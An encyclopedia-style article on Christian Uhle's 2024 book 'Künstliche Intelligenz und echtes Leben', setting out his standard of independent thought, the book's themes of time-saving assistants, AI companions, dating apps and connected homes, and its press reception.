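# Christian Uhle's "Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben": arguments and reception

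## The book, its author and its standard for a good life

*Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben* (*Artificial Intelligence and Real Life* in the publisher's English) is a German non-fiction book by the Berlin philosopher Christian Uhle about artificial intelligence (AI) and the good life. S. Fischer published the 304-page book for general readers on 9 October 2024. It examines the claims people make for new technology: that apps will free up time, that online dating will bring people closer together, and that AI will offer support around the clock. According to S. Fischer, the central question is whether AI can help people lead a meaningful life, and Uhle looks at where a more fulfilling life really comes within reach and where people are on the wrong track.

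S. Fischer uses the English title, with the subtitle "Philosophical Orientation for a Good Future", on a page where it offers translation rights to publishers abroad, so the title is not evidence that an English edition exists.

The German title is easy to confuse with *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life"), an essay by another German philosopher, Richard David Precht, especially since Uhle's own previous book was about the meaning of life. Precht's publisher presents the essay as an inquiry into what AI does to people's image of themselves and of humanity, and into the limits they must set for AI. Uhle seems to start more concretely, with what people are told a product will do for them.

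The publisher, S. Fischer, and the bookseller Schweitzer, which reproduces the German blurb, name three themes in Uhle's *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben*. The first is the personal AI, an assistant that accompanies one person through everyday tasks and decisions, which S. Fischer expects in the near future. The second is the virtual partner, a chatbot or simulated character that someone treats as a friend or lover. The third is the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that exchange data over a network and respond to the people around them. S. Fischer says virtual partners and networked surroundings are no longer niche. Neither listing includes a table of contents or shows how Uhle orders these themes and divides the book's 304 pages among them.

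### From the meaning of life to AI

Uhle, born in 1988, came to AI through his interest in the meaning of life, which has occupied him for years, according to his biography on S. Fischer's page. The biography also lists academic research on social transformations, many lectures and guest articles, and work as philosophical adviser to "Streetphilosophy", a series on the Franco-German television channel arte.

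Some of that research concerned digital technology. The author's note to Uhle's earlier essay *Auf dem Weg zu einer digitalen Vernunft* ("On the Way to a Digital Reason") places him at the Institut für ökologische Wirtschaftsforschung, a German institute for ecological economics, in a junior research group on digitalisation and social-ecological change. The Org's career profile *Christian Uhle* also lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy and physics from Münster, a master's in philosophy from the Humboldt University in Berlin, and a teaching post in Karlsruhe from 2023 on how digitalisation and AI affect meaning in life. Such sites compile their profiles from other material, so the Karlsruhe post is likely but not certain. If the profile is right, Uhle was teaching the subjects of his two books together before the second was published.

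S. Fischer published the first of these books, Uhle's 496-page *Wozu das alles?* (*What's it all about?*), on 27 April 2022, and a paperback followed in October 2023. The publisher's page describes a journey into what really matters, with philosophy as the compass. It says that most people wonder at some point what makes a good life, whether when facing death or a crisis or simply at work. According to the page, they find plenty of answers but have trouble telling the well-founded ones from nonsense, and Uhle draws on psychology and sociology as well as philosophy to do this.

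This carries over quite directly to AI. In 2022 the oversupply consisted of offers of meaning, and in 2024 it consists of promises made for technology, many of which are also claims about how to live well. The promise that an assistant will leave more time for the essentials, for example, combines the claim that the assistant saves time with the claim that a shortage of time is what keeps a person from the essentials. Engineers can check the first, but the second is the sort of claim Uhle had already spent almost five hundred pages on. The publisher's texts also suggest this continuity. S. Fischer calls the new book an "Orientierungshilfe", an aid to finding one's bearings, and says that AI will certainly change society before asking in which direction.

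A compass shows a walker where north is but leaves the choice of destination to the walker. It is hard to tell from the publisher's metaphor whether Uhle means to leave readers a similar choice, but there is a hint that he does. In June 2023 he discussed meaning in life and work on a podcast, and the show notes for Big Careers, Small Children's *Christian Uhle* (2023) open with the remark that "we all have different sources of meaning in our lives". The notes do not name the speaker. If the words are Uhle's, he can hardly judge every technology against one way of living, since the same device could serve one person's life well and do nothing for another's.

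### What "philosophical orientation" involves

The subtitle's "philosophical orientation" is best understood as help in judging which uses of a technology serve a good life. A reader could have a forecast of what AI will be able to do and a manual for operating it, and still not know whether to want it.

Uhle's approach can be reconstructed as a method with four steps. The first is to identify a promise that someone makes for AI, and the second is to ask which human need the promise appeals to. The third is to ask whether the technology meets that need or only something that resembles it. The fourth is to judge the use, which may mean welcoming it in one setting and declining it in another. This sequence is an interpretation, since Uhle does not set it out in the essay on digital reason and S. Fischer does not attribute it to him.

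Parts of this account are still well supported. The publisher, S. Fischer, says Uhle starts from promises and sorts real potential from false leads, and it quotes a *Welt am Sonntag* reviewer who describes much the same procedure. There is less evidence that he moves from promises to needs. That claim rests mainly on an announcement for a talk by Uhle, written by the Literaturhaus Hamburg, a literary venue, and included in Rausgegangen's *Philosophisches Café* listing. The organisers write that Uhle asks whether and how the promises of AI connect with a basic human longing for meaning in life and for an understanding of the world. They also ask whether AI might offer a way out of the hamster wheel of everyday life, and how people can make these technologies their own without coming under their control.

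If the organisers describe Uhle's view correctly, the link would explain why people respond to advertising for a calendar app or a chatbot with hopes that seem too large for the product. They want a life that makes sense to them, and the product stands in for it. The link would also explain how a technology can do exactly what its makers said and still disappoint. But this account relies on a machine translation of the organisers' words, and the point about disappointment is an inference from them.

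### The check against Uhle's own words

The essay on digital reason is the best test of this reading because Uhle argues in his own voice there. It predates the 2024 book, so it can show how he thinks about such questions but not what the book says. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin published it after a shorter version had appeared in "Auf einen Keks mit Leibniz" (roughly, "Over a biscuit with Leibniz"), Uhle's column in the Leibniz Association's magazine.

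Uhle begins by observing that being reasonable is often no fun, as when it means skipping the last beer, and that some situations are so complicated that nobody knows what the reasonable choice would be. Software seems to offer a way out. Apps tell people what to eat and when to go to bed, algorithms sift piles of job applications, and self-driving cars are supposed to put an end to reckless overtaking. Uhle asks whether this smart technology begins a new age of reason, and his employer at the time summarised the piece in English as *On the road to digital reason?*

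Uhle's answer is no, and he bases it on an old account of what a human being is. For Aristotle, he writes, a knife is a knife because it can cut, and a human being is human because of the ability to think. Fulfilling oneself therefore includes using and improving that ability. Most philosophers, he adds, have agreed that this ability needs training and can wither. Kant stressed how hard it is to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and Leibniz warned against being governed by our passions. So reason frees people both from their own impulses and from others who would gladly think for them out of self-interest.

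Uhle then distinguishes "smart" from "vernünftig" (reasonable). An algorithm can work out whether somebody has run enough kilometres today, or who gets a loan. Uhle calls this instrumental rationality at most, the skill of finding a good route to a goal that a programmer has set. To make a reasonable decision, a person must first think freely and independently about the goals, the value judgements behind them and the grounds for both. A running app can compare the distance with the target, but the runner has to consider whether the target is sensible and why they care about meeting it.

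Uhle's claim that digital applications cannot ask why has aged, since a current chatbot will question a user's goals at some length if the user wants it to. He could reply that producing objections is not the same as reflecting on them, but then the dispute is about what reflection is. His argument about the user holds up better. If a decision is reasonable only when the person making it has thought it through, a more capable machine doesn't help a user who skips the thinking.

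If a critic objected that this asks too much, since sensible people rely on doctors and tax advisers all the time, Uhle could answer with Jean-Paul Sartre's view that human beings are "condemned" to freedom. On this view, people still make the decision themselves when they take a friend's advice or follow a superior's order. Uhle writes that they can deny responsibility for it but cannot hand that responsibility over completely. He calls the relief that digital processes promise a medal with two sides, and he thinks people may accept the support as long as they keep thinking for themselves and questioning the results.

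The essay partly confirms the four-step reading. In it, Uhle takes an attractive-sounding promise and tests it against an idea of what is good for people, as S. Fischer says he does in the book. He also puts the examination of goals and reasons at the centre, which fits "orientation" well. But he does not ask which need the promise appeals to. His standard is independent thought, a capacity that people should keep using whether or not they feel a need for it.

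An assistant that makes decisions for a tired person might easily pass a standard based on needs, because the person wanted rest and got it. But if the standard is the capacity for independent thought, the effect on the person's judgement after a year of not using it would matter. Uhle may well apply both standards in the book, but in the essay he commits himself only to the second. That standard is fairly demanding and rests on the premise that thinking is what makes us human. Readers who think the point of life is love, or work done well, could accept his warning about algorithms and still find this premise too narrow.

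### What "echtes Leben" could mean

The German adjective "echt" can mean "real" or "genuine", and the title's meaning depends on the translation. "Real life" can mean everyday life, as opposed to the laboratory or science fiction, or life away from screens. "Genuine life" sounds more severe because it suggests that some lives, perhaps one spent with a virtual partner, are counterfeit.

The first sense has the most support. S. Fischer chose "real" for its English title, and its description opens with everyday life alongside a personal AI. The Literaturhaus Hamburg writes that Uhle is concerned with AI's concrete opportunities and dangers in the real world. Only one source supports reading the title as life away from screens, an endorsement by the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald that appears with the German blurb. Grunwald writes that AI, properly used, can and will contribute to a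 good life, and inserts the word "analogue" with an exclamation mark. This is his own gloss, which the publisher uses as marketing, and it shows how one sympathetic reader understood the title.

Nothing from Uhle, S. Fischer or the organisers in Hamburg supports the severe reading, that people who live closely with machines are not really living. The title is also mild evidence against it, because it joins artificial intelligence and real life with "und" (and) rather than "oder" (or), which would have presented them as rivals. Grunwald likewise describes artificial intelligence as contributing to real life. Uhle's essay on digital reason borrows from Aristotle an ideal of self-realisation that a reader could develop into a theory of the genuine life, but Uhle does not call that ideal "echt" there.

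"Real" in this everyday sense directs attention to what a technology does to ordinary days, but it does not define a good result. The publisher, S. Fischer, describes one in several words and defines none of them. Its English text asks whether AI can help people lead a "meaningful" life, its German text asks about a "better" one ("ein besseres Leben"), and both go on to mention a more fulfilling life. The English word was presumably chosen for how it sounds on a rights page, but it sets a different test from the German. A machine that does the ironing makes most people's lives a little better, but few of them would call their lives more meaningful for it. Given *Wozu das alles?* and the essay, "meaningful" is probably closer to what Uhle has in mind. An AI product could then work as promised and please its users but still fall short of his standard.

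## What the book says about saved time, relief and human connection

S. Fischer names three promises, each with an exclamation mark: more time, closer ties and relief around the clock. It calls such promises "glittering" but does not say which of them Uhle thinks hold, presumably because it wants people to buy the book to find out. Uhle's earlier essay on digital reason gives his own argument about relief and smart devices. Neither S. Fischer nor the organisers of his Hamburg talk report what he concludes about time, dating and virtual partners.

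### More time

The promise that AI will save time sounds most attractive in another German book, Meckel and Steinacker's *Alles überall* ("Everything Everywhere"). They ask readers to imagine a personal assistant that organises the day so well that tiresome recurring tasks disappear. People could then take up the trombone again, perfect their sourdough or work for a local aid organisation. The picture is persuasive because nobody would want to hand these activities to the assistant.

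The promise that AI will save time is true for some chores, because doing them faster does not create more of them. A household files one tax return a year, and a tenant with a broken boiler has one letter to write to the landlord. If an assistant cuts such a job from three hours to one, the other two hours stay free.

In Rausgegangen's listing for Uhle's Hamburg talk, the organisers ask whether AI promises an exit from "the hamster wheels of everyday life". The question is less about saving time than about escaping other people's demands. Working faster may not provide that escape, since the demands may then come faster too. The organisers do not give Uhle's answer.

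An invented example, not Uhle's, shows how the saved time could disappear. Someone spends two hours a day answering 20 messages, at six minutes each. An AI assistant cuts this to three minutes a message, which saves an hour a day. If colleagues and customers then come to expect 40 answers a day, the work takes two hours again. At 50 answers, it would take half an hour longer than it did before the assistant arrived. A tool that makes each task twice as fast saves time only if the number of tasks less than doubles.

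The example assumes that every message takes equally long and that the three minutes include checking what the assistant wrote. It also assumes that someone else sets the number of messages, and that this number rises when answering becomes easier. The number can rise without anyone ordering it. If the correspondents have assistants too, writing takes them less time, so they send more messages, which the recipients then have to spend time reading.

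People would keep the saved time where something other than effort limits the amount of work, as with the tax return, or where they can refuse the extra messages. They would also keep it if an employer still expected only 20 answers and let them go home afterwards. A defender of the technology could fairly argue that 40 answers are better. At a doctor's surgery, twice as many patients would get a reply, which may be worth more than an hour off. But this would improve the service without giving the worker the free time that was promised.

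An employer could also take the whole gain at once by doubling the target on the day it introduces the assistant. The firm's output figures would then look like a success, but they would not show whether any employee had gained any time.

Meckel and Steinacker's own picture contains the same conflict. Right after their trombone and sourdough examples, they ask what it would be like if AI also gave economic growth a new push. An economy can divide its gains between leisure and output, as richer countries have done before, but nobody can spend the same hour on both. Someone still has to decide how to use the time a calendar app saves.

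Uhle's essay on digital reason suggests how he might approach the question of saved time. He distinguishes finding a good route to a goal from considering whether the goal is worth having. An assistant that clears an inbox quickly does the first, but the user still has to decide whether all those messages deserve an answer and what the essentials are that the saved time is meant for. On this view, saving an hour only gives the user an opportunity. This applies his distinction to a case the essay does not discuss, and his verdict on time in the 2024 book could be more or less favorable.

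### Relief and company around the clock

In its English text, S. Fischer describes AI as offering "relief and support" at all hours. The German blurb has "Entlastung und Begleitung", and "Begleitung" is closer to "accompaniment". The German wording therefore covers both taking a burden away and keeping someone company. These meet different needs, since a tired person wants fewer things to do, while a worried person may only want company.

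The strongest argument for round-the-clock help is that it is available when no other help is. Someone awake at three in the morning with a letter from the tax office can ask a chatbot what it means, when otherwise they would usually lie awake until the office opens. For a person who looks after a sick parent or finds official German hard to read, this relief may determine whether they manage at all.

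In his essay, Uhle accepts such help on the condition that people keep thinking for themselves. This is the clearest verdict he gives in his own words on any of these promises, though the essay is older than the book and concerns algorithms in general, not today's assistants. The condition is a sensible test in many cases. People give up no judgement when an assistant copies figures into a form, but they might give up a good deal if they simply follow its advice on whether to leave a job.

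People look for relief when they are tired, and questioning a result takes energy, so the condition is hardest to meet when the promise is most tempting. Uhle could reply that people can do the thinking beforehand, by deciding on a rested day which matters to delegate and which to keep. That seems workable for shopping and appointments, but it works less well for worries at three in the morning, which are usually about something nobody planned for.

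In its English summary of the essay, Uhle's employer at the time, the institute for ecological economics, raises a different worry. It says people build technologies to overcome "exactly what makes us human", by which it means impulsiveness, prejudice, emotion and confused feelings. This fits poorly with the essay, where Uhle follows Aristotle in seeing the ability to think as what makes us human. The summary may just be imprecise, but the two views can be reconciled if reasoning is something people practise on their own impulses. A device that settled every temptation in advance would then leave its user few chances to practise.

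Help and companionship are also hard to separate in practice. Doering (2026), in *Die romantische Liebe zu KI-Gefährten* ("Romantic Love for AI Companions"), observes that AI applications now serve as advisers, coaches, confidants, friends and lovers as well as work aids. A single app can fill several of these roles, so someone who asks it about a tax letter at three in the morning may come back the next night to talk about their marriage.

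### Online dating

Dating apps and virtual partners both appeal to the wish to be close to someone. A dating app is presented only as a way to connect with other people, whereas a virtual partner takes the other person's place. Users can judge a dating app by whether it leads to a relationship, after which they no longer need it.

A chapter on the psychology of online dating from the publisher Psychosozial-Verlag says that go-betweens have long existed, but that the principles by which people date have changed. According to the chapter, dating reached Germany from America around the 1960s, when people, above all in the cities, began to meet near-strangers from outside their own social circle. They treated a date as something special and put money, time and feeling into it. Strangers were therefore going out together before the apps existed. The apps change how strangers find each other and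 how much money, time and feeling each meeting takes.

The case for that change is strongest for people with few potential partners in their own circle, such as a gay teenager in a village or a widower whose friends are all couples. An app may give them some chance of finding someone when they would otherwise have almost none. Nothing in Uhle's documented views seems to count against this.

Dating apps raise the same doubt as messages. If an app makes it easy to contact fifty people, each contact may get less attention, and those fifty people are also dividing their attention among many others. The older kind of date presumably mattered partly because it took an evening, a dinner and some nerve. Easier contact could then increase the number of meetings while making each one mean less. A dating company also loses two customers whenever a couple is happy enough to delete the app, although a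 service that never produced couples would soon lose its reputation. These points don't show that online dating fails, only that the number of contacts is poor evidence of connection.

Uhle's own verdict on dating is missing here. His publisher, S. Fischer, lists dating among the glittering promises of new technologies. "Glittering" sounds sceptical, but the publisher applies it to all these promises.

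### Virtual partners

According to stol.it's *Verliebt in einen Bot* ("In Love with a Bot"), the companion app Replika advertises a character that users can shape to their taste and that is "always on your side". The company reports more than 42 million registered users worldwide, but this figure doesn't show how many return to the app or fall in love with their character.

It is unclear how common relationships with AI companions are. S. Fischer wrote in 2024 that virtual partners were "no longer niche", while Kuhn, in the Goethe-Institut article *Artificial empathy*, calls AI companions a growing niche. The two may be referring to different groups, since many more people will have tried a companion than would call one a partner.

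At least some users are seriously attached to their virtual partners, which counts against dismissing these relationships as pretence. Doering reports that journalists and researchers have documented numerous romantic relationships between a user and a single AI companion, some lasting years, in which the users experienced intimacy, passion and commitment. The psychologist Jessica Szczuka of the University of Duisburg-Essen told stol.it that the feelings can seem very real to those who have them and can partly resemble feelings between people.

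In the subtitle, Doering describes this love as "echt und unecht zugleich" (genuine and not genuine at once), using the same adjective as Uhle's title. One way to read this is to separate the feeling from the relationship. A woman who misses her chatbot during a long flight has a real feeling, but it is much less clear that anything misses her in return.

This matters if she wanted someone to know her and choose her, but not if she wanted comfort at the end of a bad day, which she got. Many people are also devoted to a dog without asking whether it chose them. A friend who sometimes tells her she was wrong gives her a reason to believe him when he says she was right. A companion that is always on her side, as Replika's slogan promises, gives her no such reason. The makers could design a companion that disagrees, but the objection would then have to be that nobody is there to disagree, which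 is a claim about the nature of chatbots and much harder to prove.

Virtual partners may be more than a substitute for people who have no one else. In *Du musst nicht einsam sein, um dich in eine KI zu verlieben* ("You Don't Have to Be Lonely to Fall in Love with an AI"), Reinboth interviews the journalist Christoph Koch, who has written a book about relationships with AI. The introduction to the interview says anyone can fall in love with an AI, including people who do not want to and are happy with their partner. Koch also describes users who disagree about which uses of AI go too far. Some let an AI coach them but find romance with one crazy, while others have a romance with a chatbot but would never use AI to recreate a dead sister.

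Loneliness may still play a part for many users. If a survey found that people with an AI friend were lonelier than others, that wouldn't show that the AI had made them lonelier. Lonelier people may have been more likely to look for company from an AI. Similarly, people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, but the pills may still be helping. Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use, such as a move to a new town or a long illness at home. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow people from before they began using a companion or, better, randomly assign volunteers to use one or go without.

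That doesn't show that companion chatbots are harmless either, since time with them may well replace time with friends for some users. The case for artificial company is probably strongest for widowed or housebound people, who may spend little time with friends anyway.

S. Fischer does not report what Uhle concludes about virtual partners. His documented standard, independent thought, is a good test for a machine that gives advice. It is less helpful here because a person can think clearly about a chatbot, know exactly what it is, and still love it.

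### Connected surroundings

S. Fischer mentions the Internet of Things in the same sentence as virtual partners but doesn't say what benefit it promises. The promise is usually convenience, closely followed by safety, as with heating that comes on before anyone gets home or a stove that switches itself off. Such a stove may let someone in the early stages of dementia stay in their own flat for another two years, and it would be odd to complain that it spares them a decision.

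The publisher's material does not include Uhle's conclusions about connected surroundings in the book. The closest available source is his essay on digital reason. The institute's summary of the essay refers to an "armada of smart devices", which suggests that he was considering more than the phone.

Uhle accepts digital help on the condition that people keep questioning the results, which is harder with connected devices. Users can doubt a result that an app shows on a screen, but they may never learn of one that a connected room acts on. This usually matters little, because people don't need to reason about things like room temperature. It matters more when the device acts on a view of how its owner ought to live. In the essay, Uhle writes about apps that tell people when to go to bed and about the reasonable person who skips the last beer. A networked flat could turn down the lights at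 eleven and lock the fridge. Its owner would then have a sensible evening without having chosen it, and would have to find and change a setting to get the beer.

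## Reviews, sales and public discussion

On its English page for Uhle's book, S. Fischer quotes a sentence or two from each of three critics. The quotes are all favorable, but none includes any of the book's conclusions, such as which promises Uhle thinks AI can keep.

### Three press reviews

In a review for the Cologne daily *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, Ulla Jürgensonn writes that Uhle explains very complex connections in a way people can understand, and calls his tone "pleasantly calm". Clear explanation matters here because general readers can hardly judge a promise about AI without knowing roughly what the system does. But both remarks are about how Uhle writes, and a critic who rejected his conclusions could still make them. Readers who expect AI to upend their working lives within a few years might also want him to sound more worried.

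Vera Linß discussed the book on "Studio 9", a politics and culture programme on the national public radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur. Linß called it very inspiring and "a contribution to getting this debate going". S. Fischer's excerpt leaves out which debate Linß meant. By October 2024 Germans had been arguing about AI for almost two years, since the release of ChatGPT, so Linß may have meant a narrower debate about what people want the technology to do in their own lives. If so, Linß was crediting Uhle with raising a question that others had neglected, which is substantial praise whether or not Linß liked his answer.

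Marie-Luise Goldmann, writing in the national Sunday newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, says the most about the book's content. She writes that Uhle "takes prominent AI promises apart" and weighs their potential to make the world a better place, in an entertaining and unbiased way. Taking the promises apart suggests that he rejects them, but weighing their potential leaves the result open, so it is hard to tell from her description how many he thinks hold up.

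A better world is also a broader standard than the better or more meaningful life that S. Fischer writes about. An AI system that helps chemists find a new antibiotic makes the world better without changing how most people spend their days. Goldmann may only be borrowing a slogan from the technology industry, but one sentence isn't enough to tell.

The publisher chose these sentences, so readers cannot judge from them how critical the full reviews were. For example, a publisher could quote a reviewer's remark that a book is entertaining and leave out a longer complaint that it is too easy on technology companies. The English translation adds a smaller uncertainty. "Unbiased" could stand for a German word closer to "open-minded" or for one closer to "balanced", and an author who starts with an open mind may still end up strongly favouring one side.

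The quotations are better evidence of the attention the book received. A regional daily, a public radio station and a national Sunday paper all covered it, and many non-fiction books get no such coverage.

### Armin Grunwald's endorsement

Grunwald, who has advised the German parliament on the consequences of technology for many years, goes further than the three critics. Schweitzer includes his praise in the blurb on its listing for Uhle's book. Grunwald calls Uhle expert, philosophically up to date, and always understandable and entertaining. He also says Uhle "shows" that AI can and will contribute to a good "analogue" life if we use it properly.

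Grunwald's sentence is an endorsement. Publishers usually ask well-known people for endorsements before a book comes out, and they print only the favourable ones. Grunwald knows the subject, which gives his praise some weight, and he had presumably read the manuscript. He is unlikely to have described an attack on AI in these words, so his sentence is fair evidence that Uhle approves of at least some uses of AI.

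An analogue life, for Grunwald, is presumably one spent mostly away from screens. AI would then do the most good by taking over whatever keeps people at a screen, for example by filling in a parent's forms in ten minutes so that the parent gets to the playground by four. A virtual partner does the opposite, however comforting it is, because the relationship itself takes place on a screen. An author who shared Grunwald's ideal would have to rate virtual partners rather low. S. Fischer does not report whether Uhle does.

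Grunwald's claim depends on what "properly" ("ordentlich") means. If proper use simply means use that makes life better, the claim is true by definition. If "properly" has a separate meaning, such as the condition in Uhle's essay on digital reason that people keep thinking for themselves, the claim could be false. For example, a clerk might question every draft the assistant produces and still go home no earlier, because the employer now expects twice as many replies.

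Grunwald could answer that "we" includes employers and lawmakers, and that an office that keeps the whole gain for itself is not using AI properly. That seems reasonable, but it makes the condition much harder to meet, since the clerk cannot meet it alone.

Uhle's own words support "can" better than "will". In the essay he sees two sides to digital relief and says people may accept it on a condition, but he does not predict that they will meet it. His warning that the ability to think can wither gives some reason to doubt that they will. S. Fischer's description of the book also presents both real potential and false leads. Uhle may have grown more confident by 2024, but the only documented sign of this is Grunwald's sentence.

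### Criticism and sales

Neither S. Fischer nor Schweitzer quotes an objection to the book or a reply from Uhle. Both companies sell the book, so these omissions don't show that critics had no objections. Academic journals rarely review popular non-fiction, so a lack of scholarly responses would be weak evidence of the argument's quality.

Later readers could reasonably complain about the book's age. In 2024 S. Fischer placed the personal AI "in the near future". Critics that autumn were reading about a companion most people did not yet have, while a reader in 2026 can compare the book with an assistant that already answers some of their mail. Uhle could reply that he is asking what people should want from such an assistant, and that this question will stay relevant longer than any product. That reply works well for his points about goals and reasons, but less well for his claims about what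 machines cannot do, one of which, in the essay on digital reason, has already aged badly.

S. Fischer's page for the book, written for foreign publishers, gives no sales figures and mentions no place on a bestseller list. A place on the best-known German list, published weekly in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, would interest those publishers, but S. Fischer's staff may have left it out or never updated the page, so the book may still have made the list. A book can also sell steadily for years without selling enough in a single week to appear there. The page names no foreign publisher that has bought the translation rights, but that does not show that none has.

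The sales of *Wozu das alles?* can't substitute for the missing figures for *Künstliche Intelligenz und echtes Leben*. People buy books about the meaning of life for many occasions, and such a book may keep selling long after one about current technology is out of date. A poster for a talk that describes Uhle as a bestselling author could be referring to either book.

### Talks and the evening in Hamburg

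S. Fischer presents Uhle as someone who often appears in public. Its biography mentions his lectures and several event series he has hosted, and calls him "the embodiment of youthful and engaged philosophy". It does not date the lectures or connect them with the AI book. His podcast conversation about meaning in life and work came out in June 2023, sixteen months before the book, so it is not part of the reception. Linß's item on "Studio 9" does belong to the reception, but S. Fischer does not say whether Uhle took part in the programme.

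The best-documented discussion of the book is an evening in the Philosophisches Café at the Literaturhaus Hamburg. Wolfram Eilenberger, a philosopher known for *Time of the Magicians*, a popular history of German-language philosophy in the 1920s, moderated it. The event listing on Rausgegangen is undated, but the organisers call the AI book Uhle's latest, so the evening probably took place after the book was published in October 2024. Tickets cost 14 euros, or 10 at the reduced rate, and were free for students who registered. A livestream cost 6 euros.

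The organisers asked broader questions than the book's publisher, S. Fischer, does. Under the heading "Why AI - and why not?", they wrote that some people see a revolution in freedom coming and others fear "further disenfranchisement". They asked what characterises machine intelligence and whether the latest advances are as groundbreaking as they seem. They also put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks, with "so-called" in front, whereas S. Fischer calls the technology's possibilities fascinating.

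The organisers asked, among other things, what rules and principles, "even values", machine intelligence follows, which bears directly on Uhle's argument. In the essay on digital reason, Uhle says that an algorithm looks for a route to a goal set by a programmer. If an assistant also follows values its makers chose, a user who leaves a decision to it relies on those values, probably without knowing what they are. For instance, someone who asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city may get advice that assumes how much money matters compared with living near friends.

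Rausgegangen does not record what Uhle answered, how many people came or whether Eilenberger disagreed with him. A moderator with philosophical training and a whole evening could have questioned Uhle's standard more closely than a short newspaper review can.

The organisers' announcement said the discussion would cover what AI might mean for people, but also "the possible nonsense". Rausgegangen's text is a machine translation, and the German probably played on "Sinn" and "Unsinn". "Sinn" is also the German word for the meaning of life, the subject of Uhle's previous book, so the pun would have linked the two books.
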